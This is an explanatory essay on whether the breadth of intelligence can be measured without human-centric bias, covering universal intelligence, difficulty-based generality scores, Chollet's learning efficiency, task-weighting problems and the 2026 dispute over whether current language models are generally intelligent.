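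An environment's complexity doesn't determine how hard it is. A short program could set Yudkowsky's hash problem, for instance, which no mind could solve in the time available. Legg and Hutter observe that a complex environment can be easy, since it might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. In Legg and Veness's sample, nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more, and they found many of the environments incomprehensible once the programs reached 30 symbols. A high score therefore requires more than spotting trivial patterns, but an agent could still earn one without being able to do most of what people do.

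Hibbard also questions the use of Occam's razor, which is a rule for choosing the shorter of two explanations when both fit. But the programs in Legg and Hutter's formula are problems for the agent to solve, and longer ones tend to be harder, so arguably they should count for more. Legg and Hutter favour short programs because an agent has to guess what kind of environment it is in, and should expect a simple one.

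The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the expectation that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They know of no serious foundation for it, and they think people differ enormously in what they mean by "simple". Goldblum and colleagues' finding that data on unrelated subjects has patterns in common is some evidence for a weak version of the expectation. But the world could have plenty of patterns without each extra bit making an environment half as likely.

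Alexander suggests comparing two agents by an election instead, in which each environment votes for whichever agent earns more there. This would also avoid adding up rewards from very different environments. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that Legg and Hutter's formula assumes we can meaningfully combine such rewards into one number. But there are infinitely many environments, so the election needs a rule for which groups of them are large enough to win. Alexander's rule uses a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter. Free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down, and the winner can depend on which one is used.

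### Where humans would come

Armstrong guessed in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* that humans would score very low on the scale behind AIXI, because they would be hopeless at predicting what a random complicated Turing machine would do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict that.

Armstrong's example supports his guess less than it seems to, because the formula gives complicated environments so little weight. Humans could fail in nearly all of them and lose hardly any of their score. Alexander considers the greater weight on simple environments a fault, but it would help humans.

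Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about harder ones. Much of the brain processes information from the senses, so people might do no better than some learning programs on streams of abstract symbols. Legg and Veness report a related experiment, by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which humans did no better than a simple form of Q-learning. The environments had only three, six or nine states, and the reward moved between them along a fixed random path. Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people.

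Majumdar writes that humans don't satisfy any formal notion of generality, and gives their failure at large-scale arithmetic as an example. But universal intelligence is a score with no pass mark, so humans can't fail it. Their score would mean little on its own, because some environments give every agent the same reward. It would have to be compared with the scores of chimpanzees, simple programs and an agent that acts at random.

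Nobody could calculate a human's exact score, because K is not computable in general, but sampling could give an estimate. At five seconds per turn, a volunteer would need 139 hours to complete 100,000 turns on one program. Repeating Legg and Veness's test on 10,000 programs would take her nearly 700 years of full-time work. A hundred volunteers could instead take one program each and finish in about three and a half weeks of full-time work, which would give a rough average for people in general. The researchers would also have to decide whether to allow computers, since a volunteer with one could program a Q-learner and copy its choices.

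The estimate would apply to only one reference machine, so the researchers would have to repeat the test on several others. If humans beat chimpanzees on every simple machine they tried, the comparative claim would gain some support from tasks that nobody had chosen with humans in mind. If the ranking changed from machine to machine, Leike and Hutter's problem would matter in practice. The human score could also depend heavily on the machine. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, to bring the test closer to the real world. People would probably do much better on that machine than on BF.

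Legg and Hutter now use the measure more cautiously. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, describes its use of the score as "not literal". It defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one with superhuman abilities in virtually every domain "of human interest and activity". It adds that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. Humans would probably score well after either change, but the score would then depend on what humans care about.

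## Can generality be measured by difficulty instead of a list of tasks?

Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity, not difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead sort tasks by difficulty, and call a mind perfectly general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty. A specialist does some hard tasks and fails at some easy ones. If this works, nobody has to divide tasks into kinds or decide how many kinds a general mind must cover.

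This also offers an answer to the idea that limited energy makes minds specialise. If three situations are equally common and rewarding, a species that copes with the two easy ones is more likely to thrive than one that copes only with the hard one. Easy tasks need fewer resources, so covering them all is the most efficient way to succeed often. Specialising is better when a few hard tasks matter much more than the rest, as echolocation does to a bat.

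### Capability and generality

Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a mind gets right. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A mind that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. So does a mind that solves half the tasks at every level from 0 to 10. To tell them apart, we also need the first moment, which gives more weight to successes on harder tasks:

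M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of a mind's successes. If a mind solves everything up to its limit and nothing beyond, this average is exactly half its capability, so 2M equals Ψ². Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore define the spread as

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and generality as 1/S. The table applies this to three minds with the same capability.

| Mind | Ψ | M | S | 1/S |
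|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything below 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the tasks at every level from 0 to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing below 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

A mind that solves half the tasks at every level of difficulty might be a specialist that solves every task about shapes and none about words. The formula detects this uneven performance even if nobody has noticed that shapes and words are different subjects. But a careless mind that gets half the tasks wrong in each subject has the same spread as the specialist.

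Spread is in the same units as difficulty, so comparing different tests requires a rescaled score. For most minds it comes to

γ = √(1 − S²/S₀²)

where S₀ is the spread of a mind with the same capability that does equally well at every level. The three minds in the table score 1, 0 and −1. (The score is negative when S is larger than S₀, which happens if a mind tends to do better on harder tasks.)

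Unlike the g factor, these scores can describe one individual without reference to anyone else. They also allow some comparisons without weights. For example, if two minds are both perfectly general, the more capable one can do everything the other can.

Generality in this sense is a poor guide to breadth when a mind can do very little. Suppose one mind solves 95% of the tasks at every level up to 5, another solves 5% of them, and neither solves anything harder. Both have a spread of

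5 × √(0.95 × 0.05) = 1.09

When the scale runs to 10, the first mind's rescaled score is 0.98 and the second's is 0.72, which is still very high for a mind that fails 19 out of 20 of the easiest tasks. A stone solves nothing, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. Judging breadth with these measures therefore also requires looking at capability, which is 4.75 for the first mind, 0.25 for the second and 0 for the stone.

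### Mazes, letters, pictures and smells

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people, who had to find routes that collected as many yellow dots as possible. The average rescaled generality was 0.31. About 66 people scored below 0, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. Some may have had a habit, such as staying near the middle, that suited only certain mazes. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

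In the letter-series test, the task is to supply a missing letter in a series such as a, c, e, g. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 artificial systems, some of them very crude, such as a program that always answers "x". Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well, with capabilities between 11 and 12. But they were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series of that type and missed simple ones with another pattern. As its inventors intended, the generality measure shows this specialization, which an average score would hide.

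For object recognition, they reanalysed an experiment by Rajalingham and colleagues with 1,472 people, five macaques and six types of neural network. Each saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown, so guessing would score 50%. Humans had the highest capability and the highest generality, and a Google network came second on both. On the easiest pictures, the humans and macaques always scored above 60%, while every network sometimes scored below that. The networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the result doesn't describe current ones.

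In the fourth test, ten rats had to distinguish new smells from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 smells to remember. If a rat's working memory held a fixed number of smells, it should do perfectly up to that number and then fail. Instead, the rats' success declined only slightly as the number grew, and their average generality was just 0.28.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also used the results of Insa-Cabrera's experiment with people and Q-learning programs. Over 140 trials the two groups had similar capability, but the programs were more general than the people. The programs had no experience outside the experiment, so this result would be very odd if generality here meant breadth in the ordinary sense.

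Each of these tests uses a single type of puzzle. Someone who counts as general on a maze test solves easy mazes reliably but may be unable to do anything else. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think their results suggest that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. That may be right, but these tests are better evidence of how consistently people perform than of how many kinds of things they can do.

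### Difficulty computed from the task

The difficulty of the maze, letter, picture and smell tasks came from features of the tasks themselves, such as the number of smells to remember. This seems to leave no room for human-centric bias, because anyone can count those smells.

The letter series used a more general measure called Levin's Kt, which adds the length of a solution in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt of 20 + 10 = 30. The difficulty of a task is the lowest Kt of any program that solves it.

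Yudkowsky's hash problem is extremely difficult by Levin's Kt, as it should be. A program that tries every string needs up to 2^4,096 steps, which adds 4,096 to its Kt. A program that already contains the secret string runs quickly but is more than 4,000 bits long.

Program length still depends on the reference machine, but changing the machine has less effect here. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, a set of notes for the later paper, points out that Legg and Hutter put program length in an exponent, which magnifies the effect. With Levin's Kt, a 100-bit translator adds at most 100 bits to the length of a solution. That would matter little for a task with a difficulty of a million, but a great deal for the letter series, where the best programs had capabilities of about 12.

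The units can matter even if everyone agrees on which tasks are harder. Hernández-Orallo notes that capability changes if we measure difficulty on a logarithmic scale, and the ranking by generality can change too. Suppose difficulty is the number of objects someone has to keep track of. Ann does every task with up to 2 objects and half of those with 2 to 8. Ben does every task with up to 16 and half of those with 16 to 32. For people like this, the spread is half the width of the range in which they get half the tasks right:

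| | Ann's range | Ann's spread | Ben's range | Ben's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 2 to 8 | 3 | 16 to 32 | 8 |
| Counting doublings | 1 to 3 | 1 | 4 to 5 | 0.5 |

Ann is more general if we count objects, but Ben is more general if we count doublings. A perfectly general mind would have a spread of 0 however we stretched the scale, but real minds aren't perfectly general.

A computed difficulty can also fail to match what an animal finds hard. The rats' low score might mean that they remembered some kinds of smell much better than others, or that the number of smells isn't what makes the task hard for a rat. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that average generality partly reflects how well the chosen difficulty explains the results. Human-centric bias can therefore return if researchers try several formulas and keep those that best predict human mistakes, because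 humans will then look general and other minds will look erratic.

### Difficulty taken from who succeeds

When nobody knows how to compute a task's difficulty, researchers can define it from the results, counting a task as hard if most subjects fail it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did this for several datasets, including computer chess tournaments, where they used the opponent's final score as a game's difficulty.

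If the subjects are human, this method guarantees much of the answer. Suppose the difficulty h of a task is the share of people who fail it, from 0 to 1. Then people as a group succeed at a share 1 − h of the tasks of difficulty h, simply because of how we defined it. That gives Ψ = 1/2, M = 1/6 and S² = 1/12. A group that did equally well at every level would have S² = 1/4, so the rescaled generality is

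√(1 − (1/12)/(1/4)) = 0.82

for any set of tasks that covers the whole range of difficulty. Dolphins would also get 0.82 if we used the share of dolphins who fail. So a high score of this type is no evidence that either species is general.

The averages for humans and other animals fit this pattern:

| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Average generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | people | the maze | 0.31 |
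| Letter series | people and programs | Levin's Kt | 0.41 |
| Object recognition | people, macaques and networks | distortion of the picture | 0.54 |
| Memory for smells | rats | number of smells | 0.28 |
| Physical tasks | orangutans | orangutans' scores | 0.74 |
| Physical and social tasks | humans, chimpanzees and orangutans | a reference set of scores | 0.91 |

The tests differ in other ways, so the source of the difficulty may not explain the whole gap. But someone who saw only the last column might conclude that orangutans are much more general than people.

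### The pool of items

Even with a perfect measure of difficulty, somebody has to choose the tasks at each level. Suppose a program solves every maze up to difficulty 5 and can do nothing else. If 19 out of 20 items at each level are mazes, its capability is 4.75. If only one in 20 is a maze, its capability is 0.25. In the same way, the measure favors humans if most of the items are things people do. Sorting tasks by difficulty removes the need to weight easy tasks against hard ones, but we still have to weight tasks of the same difficulty against one another.

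Hernández-Orallo suggests having a computer choose the tasks. It would pick a difficulty level, pick at random among all possible solutions of that difficulty, and then create a task that the solution solves. He prefers this to generating tasks directly, because many tasks that look different might have the same kind of solution. The method should produce a more varied pool than any human would write. But the solutions are programs, so the chance of picking each one depends on the programming language, and most of the tasks might mean nothing to any living creature. He accepts that critics can call such a pool arbitrary, but replies that no fixed set of tasks is natural for all humans either, let alone for all animals.

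### Scales based on how many people succeed

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measured the demands of a task on 18 separate scales, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds, knowledge of natural science, and the time the task takes. They described the levels of each scale from 0 to 5 and had the language model GPT-4o use these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from existing AI benchmarks. Its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of five people. They then tested 15 language models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right.

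The result is a profile instead of a single number. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. A profile describes breadth better than a total because it shows which demands a mind can't meet.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the scales as "population-independent". One AI model's score does stay the same when other models improve, but the levels are based on the human population. Zhou and colleagues matched the knowledge levels to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and looked up how many people reach each stage. They settled on a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can do a task at level l, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5, and then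 used it for the other scales.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested this rule, which predicts that success becomes ten times rarer with each level. They collected people's results on school and reasoning tests, and asked language models to estimate how the world's population would do on the same questions. With each level, success became about 32 times rarer on the scale for the time a task takes, 17 times rarer on attention and about five times rarer on knowledge. On comprehension, higher levels were hardly any harder for people. A level 4 on one scale can therefore be rarer than a level 4 on another, so a profile needs correcting before anyone compares its parts.

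The estimates are uncertain. Romero and colleagues tested the method by asking models to predict a whole group's results from those of a subgroup, such as one sex or country. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning tests but 12 to 16 on international school tests. The error grew with cultural distance, and they warn that the models' Western bias could end up in the scales.

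They also reply to the charge of circularity. We could take the average human foot as our unit of length, they say, and still use it to measure things that aren't feet. This is a good defence of the unit, but choosing the foot doesn't affect which of two tables is longer, whereas human failure rates can affect which of two tasks counts as harder. Because of Moravec's paradox, chess would count as easier than walking if we used computers' failure rates instead. Romero and colleagues answer that people and AI models tend to fail on the same items if the measure of difficulty is a good one, as they do with longer sums and harder anagrams. Their scales also order the levels using written descriptions, and use people mainly to set the distance between levels. So the comparison with feet works fairly well within each scale, and less well across scales.

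A difficulty scale based on human success rates can't measure how hard a task is if no human can do it. If level l means that one person in 10^(l−1) succeeds, the scale ends just below level 11, because only about eight billion people are alive. Every task beyond that has a human success rate of zero, even though some are harder than others. Written descriptions could still define higher levels, but human success rates couldn't set the distances between them.

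The questions also reflect the interests of AI researchers. Zhou and colleagues took them from benchmarks that a program could mark and on which models like GPT-4 scored below 75%. Most of the questions require no understanding of other minds and no spatial reasoning, so a model could fail at both and still do well on most of them.

### How efficiently a mind learns

All these studies test what a mind can already do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think their measures could also cover learning, with difficulty depending on how much practice and help a task needs, but they leave that for future work. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, its scope. Measuring it requires accounting for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how different the final test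 was from the practice (the generalisation difficulty).

Suppose Maria and John speak Spanish equally well after 50 lessons each, but Maria already spoke Portuguese and John spoke only English. John has learnt more efficiently, because he started with less relevant knowledge. If he can also argue with a landlord when his lessons covered only cafés and train stations, he deserves further credit for generalising. A test of their Spanish alone would not measure how efficiently they learnt or how far they could generalise from their lessons.

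The definition deals with a fault in tests of skill. Designers can get a high score by building the answers in, as engineers did with much of Deep Blue's chess, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet argues that, given enough examples, even a giant table of situations and responses could master any video game by looking up the closest match, though it would have almost no ability to learn anything new.

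To apply the definition, Chollet separates the learner from the program it produces. During training, the learner sees examples, gets feedback and builds a program for the task. The program then runs in new situations without further help from the learner. A chess program is one of these products, so its skill is evidence about the learner that made it, which may be a human engineer. A chess program can therefore beat Carlsen without being intelligent in Chollet's sense.

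The three quantities are hard to measure, though. Nobody can list everything a person knows before a test, or put a number on the practice a child gets from ordinary life. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) cites this difficulty and proposes a "g-index", a computable score inspired by Chollet's definition. Chollet's definition assumes a fixed universal computer on which all the programs run, so it too depends on the choice of reference machine.

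Chollet avoids part of the problem by fixing the priors for his test. Its tasks should assume only what psychologists think humans are born knowing about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry, not language or anything else people learn later. This makes comparisons between people and machines fairer. But a mind born with different knowledge, say about smells or echoes, would start at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledges this disadvantage for systems with fewer priors, but he thinks a human frame of reference is necessary.

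The larger choice is the scope. Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". One learner might be as efficient over all board games as another is over board games, languages and cookery. We can use the definition to compare them on either scope, but not to decide which scope to use. We could measure a learner's breadth by how its efficiency changed as we widened the scope, but we would still have to decide which tasks to add.

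## Can any definition of breadth be free of human concerns?

Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues a pool of tasks, and Chollet a scope. Some philosophers think that anyone who measures breadth will face a similar choice, and that no option is neutral. To rank minds by breadth, we have to divide what they do into separate tasks and decide how much each task counts. Neither the division nor the weights exist in nature, so people have to supply both, and what they supply will reflect what they care about.

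Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that trying to draw up an unbiased and properly weighted list of tasks and environments is either hopeless or will produce several very different but equally plausible lists. They also ask why apes aren't the standard of general intelligence, since apes presumably have it too, "despite being bad at spelling". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes a definition that includes human values from the start. It defines intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", which depends on the people measuring it as well as on the mind and its surroundings.

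Even if people have to make the choice, it won't necessarily favour them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Joseph Chen, 2026) borrows an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. People once used "fish" for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower category that left whales out, because it was more useful for stating general laws about animals. Carnap thought such a definition can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. The zoologists chose theirs to suit zoology, but that doesn't make it biased in favour of zoologists. Someone could likewise choose a definition of breadth for human reasons and find that humans do badly by it.

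### Splitting one skill into ten

Suppose Ruth can cook, sew and drive, while Tom can swim and speak the Romance languages. On a list of these five skills, Ruth is broader. Tom becomes broader if each of the ten Romance languages he speaks counts as a separate skill, but Ruth is broader again if each of the ten cuisines she can cook counts too.

| How they divide the skills | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
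| Five skills | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Languages split into ten | 3 of 14 (21%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Languages and cooking split into ten each | 12 of 23 (52%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

Neither of them has learnt anything between one row and the next. We could keep the ranking the same by giving each language a tenth of the weight that "languages" had as a single skill. But then we need to know how much languages as a whole should count compared with swimming, which is the question we started with.

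A more promising idea is to treat two skills as separate only if learning one doesn't help with the other, but how much it helps depends on the learner. A person who knows Spanish can guess what many Portuguese words mean, so the two languages would count as little more than one skill for that person. They would count as two for a program that stores whole sentences in a phrasebook, because its Spanish sentences don't help it with Portuguese. If we divide skills according to what helps a human learner, we are using a human standard again.

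How we divide cognition into abilities also affects scores in practice. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on ten abilities, including mathematics, vision and speed, weighting each at 10% of the total score. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57%. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, and GPT-5 did badly on those. If we average them into a single ability and give the resulting eight abilities equal weight, its score rises to 65%. If we instead keep the memory abilities separate and merge general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which people all learn at school, its score falls to 47%.

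Even when everyone agrees on the abilities and their weights, somebody has to choose how to combine the scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another, such as GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories. He instead averages the results of several kinds of average, some of which penalise weak abilities heavily. By his calculation, this lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%. One of these averages multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero should make its result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number chosen.

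Some researchers think nature does supply tasks. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then walks straight home, because it keeps track of how far it has gone and in which direction. People usually find their way by landmarks. According to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, realists hold that ants and people solve the same problem, path planning, by different methods. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a description humans impose, and that ants and people face different problems.

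Pluralism implies that we can't give two species the same test, which seems too strong. A researcher can let an ant and a person wander away from home and see whether each gets back, without assuming anything about how they do it. The paper also acknowledges that if every species that survives is intelligent in its own way, as pluralism implies, the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything. But the realists haven't solved the division problem either. Finding the way home across a desert and finding it through a forest could count as one task or two, and no fact about ants or people settles which.

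### When one mind can do everything another can

We can sometimes tell which of two minds is broader without deciding how much each task counts. If one mind can do everything the other can and something else as well, it is broader. Decision theorists call this dominance.

GPT-5 did at least as well as its predecessor GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, and better on seven, so no choice of weights for those ten could put GPT-4 ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue could play chess but not draughts or Go, whereas a variant of the first algorithm to master Go later broke records in chess and could also learn to play Atari video games. Tools can also produce this kind of dominance, since a person with a pocket calculator can do everything the calculator can and much more.

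Most pairs of minds can't be ranked in this way. If two minds' scores on ten tasks are unrelated, the chance that one of them leads on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. On a hundred tasks it is less than one in 10²⁹. Scores usually correlate within a species, which makes dominance more likely, but a single exception still prevents it. Dividing tasks more finely also makes exceptions easier to find. GPT-4 might have done better than GPT-5 on some small part of general knowledge, in which case scoring that part separately would end GPT-5's dominance.

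Still, we can often rank two minds when one falls just short of dominating the other. Tasks that both can do add the same amount to both scores, so the ranking depends only on tasks that one can do and the other can't. Humans can do so many things a chess program or a chimpanzee can't that only a very odd weighting would put either of them ahead. But a dolphin and an elephant each have a fair number of abilities the other lacks, so reasonable people could choose weights that put either one ahead.

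Burnell and colleagues use something like dominance when they ask whether a machine scores above the human median on all ten of their mental faculties. This avoids weighing memory against social cognition. But they still have to combine many tests into one score for memory, and they chose the faculties from research on humans. They expect AI systems to have some mental processes that humans lack, which a list of human faculties would miss.

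### Weights from the world

Perhaps we could set the weights by observation, for example by counting how often each task arises in the world. This wouldn't be biased towards humans. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or two and a half million for each person. If every animal's tasks count equally, following a scent trail will have far more weight than reading, and humans will look rather narrow.

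But we could weight each species by its total mass instead of its numbers. Schultheiss and colleagues estimate that the world's ants contain about a fifth as much carbon as its people, so human tasks would count for about five times as much as ant tasks. We could also weight species by energy use, or by number of cells, which would give bacteria far more weight than ants or humans. A Martian could measure any of these physical quantities, but we can't use physics to decide which one to weight by.

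A deeper difficulty is that physics describes what happens but not what counts as success. Water runs downhill whether or not anybody wants it to, and moving it becomes a task only when a beaver or an engineer wants it somewhere else. So to count tasks, we have to start with creatures that want things and decide which creatures to include.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to manage without wants by counting outputs. He divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of its full description in bits:

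I = log₂ N / C

A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about seven bits each, so its score is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A short program that multiplies numbers of any length can produce more different answers as the numbers get longer, but the program stays the same length, so its score rises without limit. Choi says the program knows multiplication, whereas the table has only memorised it.

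This formula applies to brains, computers and rocks alike, and it distinguishes learning a rule from storing answers. But before using it, somebody has to choose a domain, such as arithmetic or chess, and a level of description. Choi points out that a brain described as producing sentences is a different system from the same brain described as molecules producing folded proteins. Our brain cells constantly fold proteins correctly, but we wouldn't count this among a person's abilities. Choi doesn't see the need to choose as a defect, because he thinks intelligence is always intelligence about some domain. He may well be right, but then we can't use his formula to decide how many domains a broad mind should cover.

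### Tasks that help with almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that minds with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. This suggests a standard that doesn't depend on what any one species wants. A bat, a human and an alien all need to get energy and avoid damage, and all benefit from predicting what will happen next. Testing minds on tasks like these would avoid the objection that we chose the tasks to suit humans.

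Bacteria would do very well if breadth were measured by the ability to find energy and survive. They have done both for more than three billion years, but we don't usually think of them as broad. To show that humans are broader, we would have to compare how many different circumstances each can manage. Some bacteria live in boiling springs or deep inside rock, where humans can't, so someone would have to decide how much such environments should count.

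"Almost any goal" also depends on an unstated weighting of goals. For every goal that energy would serve, we can describe another that it would hinder, such as staying as cold and still as possible. If all describable goals count equally, having energy may be no more useful than lacking it. There is a good reason to ignore goals like staying cold and still, which is that creatures with a strong desire to do so would have died out. This reason isn't specific to humans, but it limits the standard to living things and anything else that has to keep itself going, rather than every possible mind.

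Prediction may be the best candidate for an all-purpose task. Joseph Chen proposes to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. But a bat is good at predicting where a moth will fly, and a banker at predicting which customers will repay a loan. We can't say which of them predicts more without deciding how to count predictions, or what counts as a benefit without knowing what they want.

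Each of these proposals removes some human bias. Dominance removes all the weights but leaves most minds unranked, counting ants produces weights that don't favour humans, and all-purpose tasks replace human wants with those of living things in general. The impossibility argument is correct that none of them gives a complete ranking of minds that follows from facts about nature alone, but definitions still differ in how biased they are towards humans.

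### Keeping humans as the standard

Chollet accepts that a choice is unavoidable and thinks we should choose the human range. He writes that a human-centred frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", because any measure of intelligence needs a well-defined range of tasks, and for now we can meaningfully assess only the range relevant to humans. He adds that we would hardly recognise a mind as intelligent if its abilities had nothing in common with ours. People readily see intelligence in an animal that uses tools, but not in an octopus that camouflages itself, although camouflage is also complex and highly adaptable.

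This shows that we need some range of tasks and that the human range is the easiest to work with, but not that the human range is necessary. Biologists can test how well an octopus camouflages itself by seeing whether predators find it, even though they can't change colour themselves. People's failure to see intelligence in camouflage is a better reason to correct the human standard than to adopt it.

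The case for using human breadth as the standard is stronger when the aim is practical. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues' 2023 framework, Levels of AGI, compares machines with skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues, some of whom worked on that framework, explain that a machine with all of people's cognitive capabilities would be a historic milestone and have countless uses. Someone who wants to know when such a machine will exist has to compare machines with people.

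According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues classify systems only as "narrow" or "general". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. Five levels are more informative than two, but using them still requires a way to count tasks and judge their variety, so the division problem also affects this scale.

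Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing the results of many human tests. They acknowledge that their equal weights are one of many possible configurations and that their sample questions are specific to English. They also warn that a total score can mislead, since a machine could score 90% while being unable to store new memories, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for specifying precisely which humans it uses for comparison.

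### Dropping the word "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition based on humans should not be called "general". They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and could also learn tasks outside the human range that have "utility". They would measure this intelligence by how quickly it learns.

The part about exceeding humans requires something close to dominance, so the tasks don't need to be weighted. It does need a list of the tasks humans can do, and in that respect it is as human-centred as the definitions its proponents criticise.

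They include the condition about utility to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks. They admit that they haven't defined utility or said how to decide which tasks are important. They mention economic value and agreement within society as options, and leave the choice to others because they think their argument doesn't depend on it. But either option brings human concerns back into the definition, because humans do the buying or the agreeing. For example, catching moths by echolocation would be important only if people, such as those running a pest control company, wanted it done.

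The choice of which tasks are important also affects their measure. If one machine learns languages in a day and card games in a month, and its rival does the reverse, the first is faster when most of the important tasks involve languages and slower when most involve cards. So two people who disagree about which tasks are important could disagree about which machine is more adaptable.

Superhuman adaptable intelligence can still be a good goal, even though it relies on a human standard. People who build machines for other people have good reason to care about what is useful to people, and this goal includes useful things that no human can do. It also avoids a misleading use of "general".

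### Doing without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel understand general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do in their informal definition, but don't think a single number can measure it. They build on a distinction by the philosopher Susan Schneider between "strict" AGI, which behaves like a normal human on ordinary mental tasks, and general intelligence in a looser sense. Any being has the looser kind if it can combine information from different senses and subjects and respond flexibly to new situations, so many animals would qualify.

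If they are right, asking exactly how general humans are makes no more sense than asking for the exact amount of variety in a garden. But we can still say that a botanical garden has more variety than a lawn. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares readily say that humans are more general than fruit flies, a comparison that doesn't need the formal theory they regret not having. An informal notion works well when one mind is far more general than the other, but it is much less useful when each can do many things that the other can't, as with people and current AI models.

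### The dispute over current AI

In February 2026, *Nature* published an essay by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argued that current AI models already have general intelligence when judged by reasonable standards and without human-centric bias. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they define breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They don't require a general mind to be perfect, to master everything or to work like a human brain. Humans count as generally intelligent even though they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

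Their main argument is about fairness. We credit other people with general intelligence after some conversation and a few displays of competence, and the best AI models now provide much stronger evidence than that. Eddy Chen states the conclusion as a conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are large language models.)

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collects replies to an essay by Eddy Chen and his co-authors. Daniel Story points out that the essay begins by describing general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It later dismisses the demand for a body as human-centric bias. But people do many things with their bodies that take considerable intelligence, so a standard based on human tasks might be expected to include some of them. Chen and his co-authors could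 reply that moving isn't a cognitive task, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel list grasping with five fingers among the things that require intelligence. Whether to count such skills is a choice about the task space, and it makes a large difference for a language model without a body.

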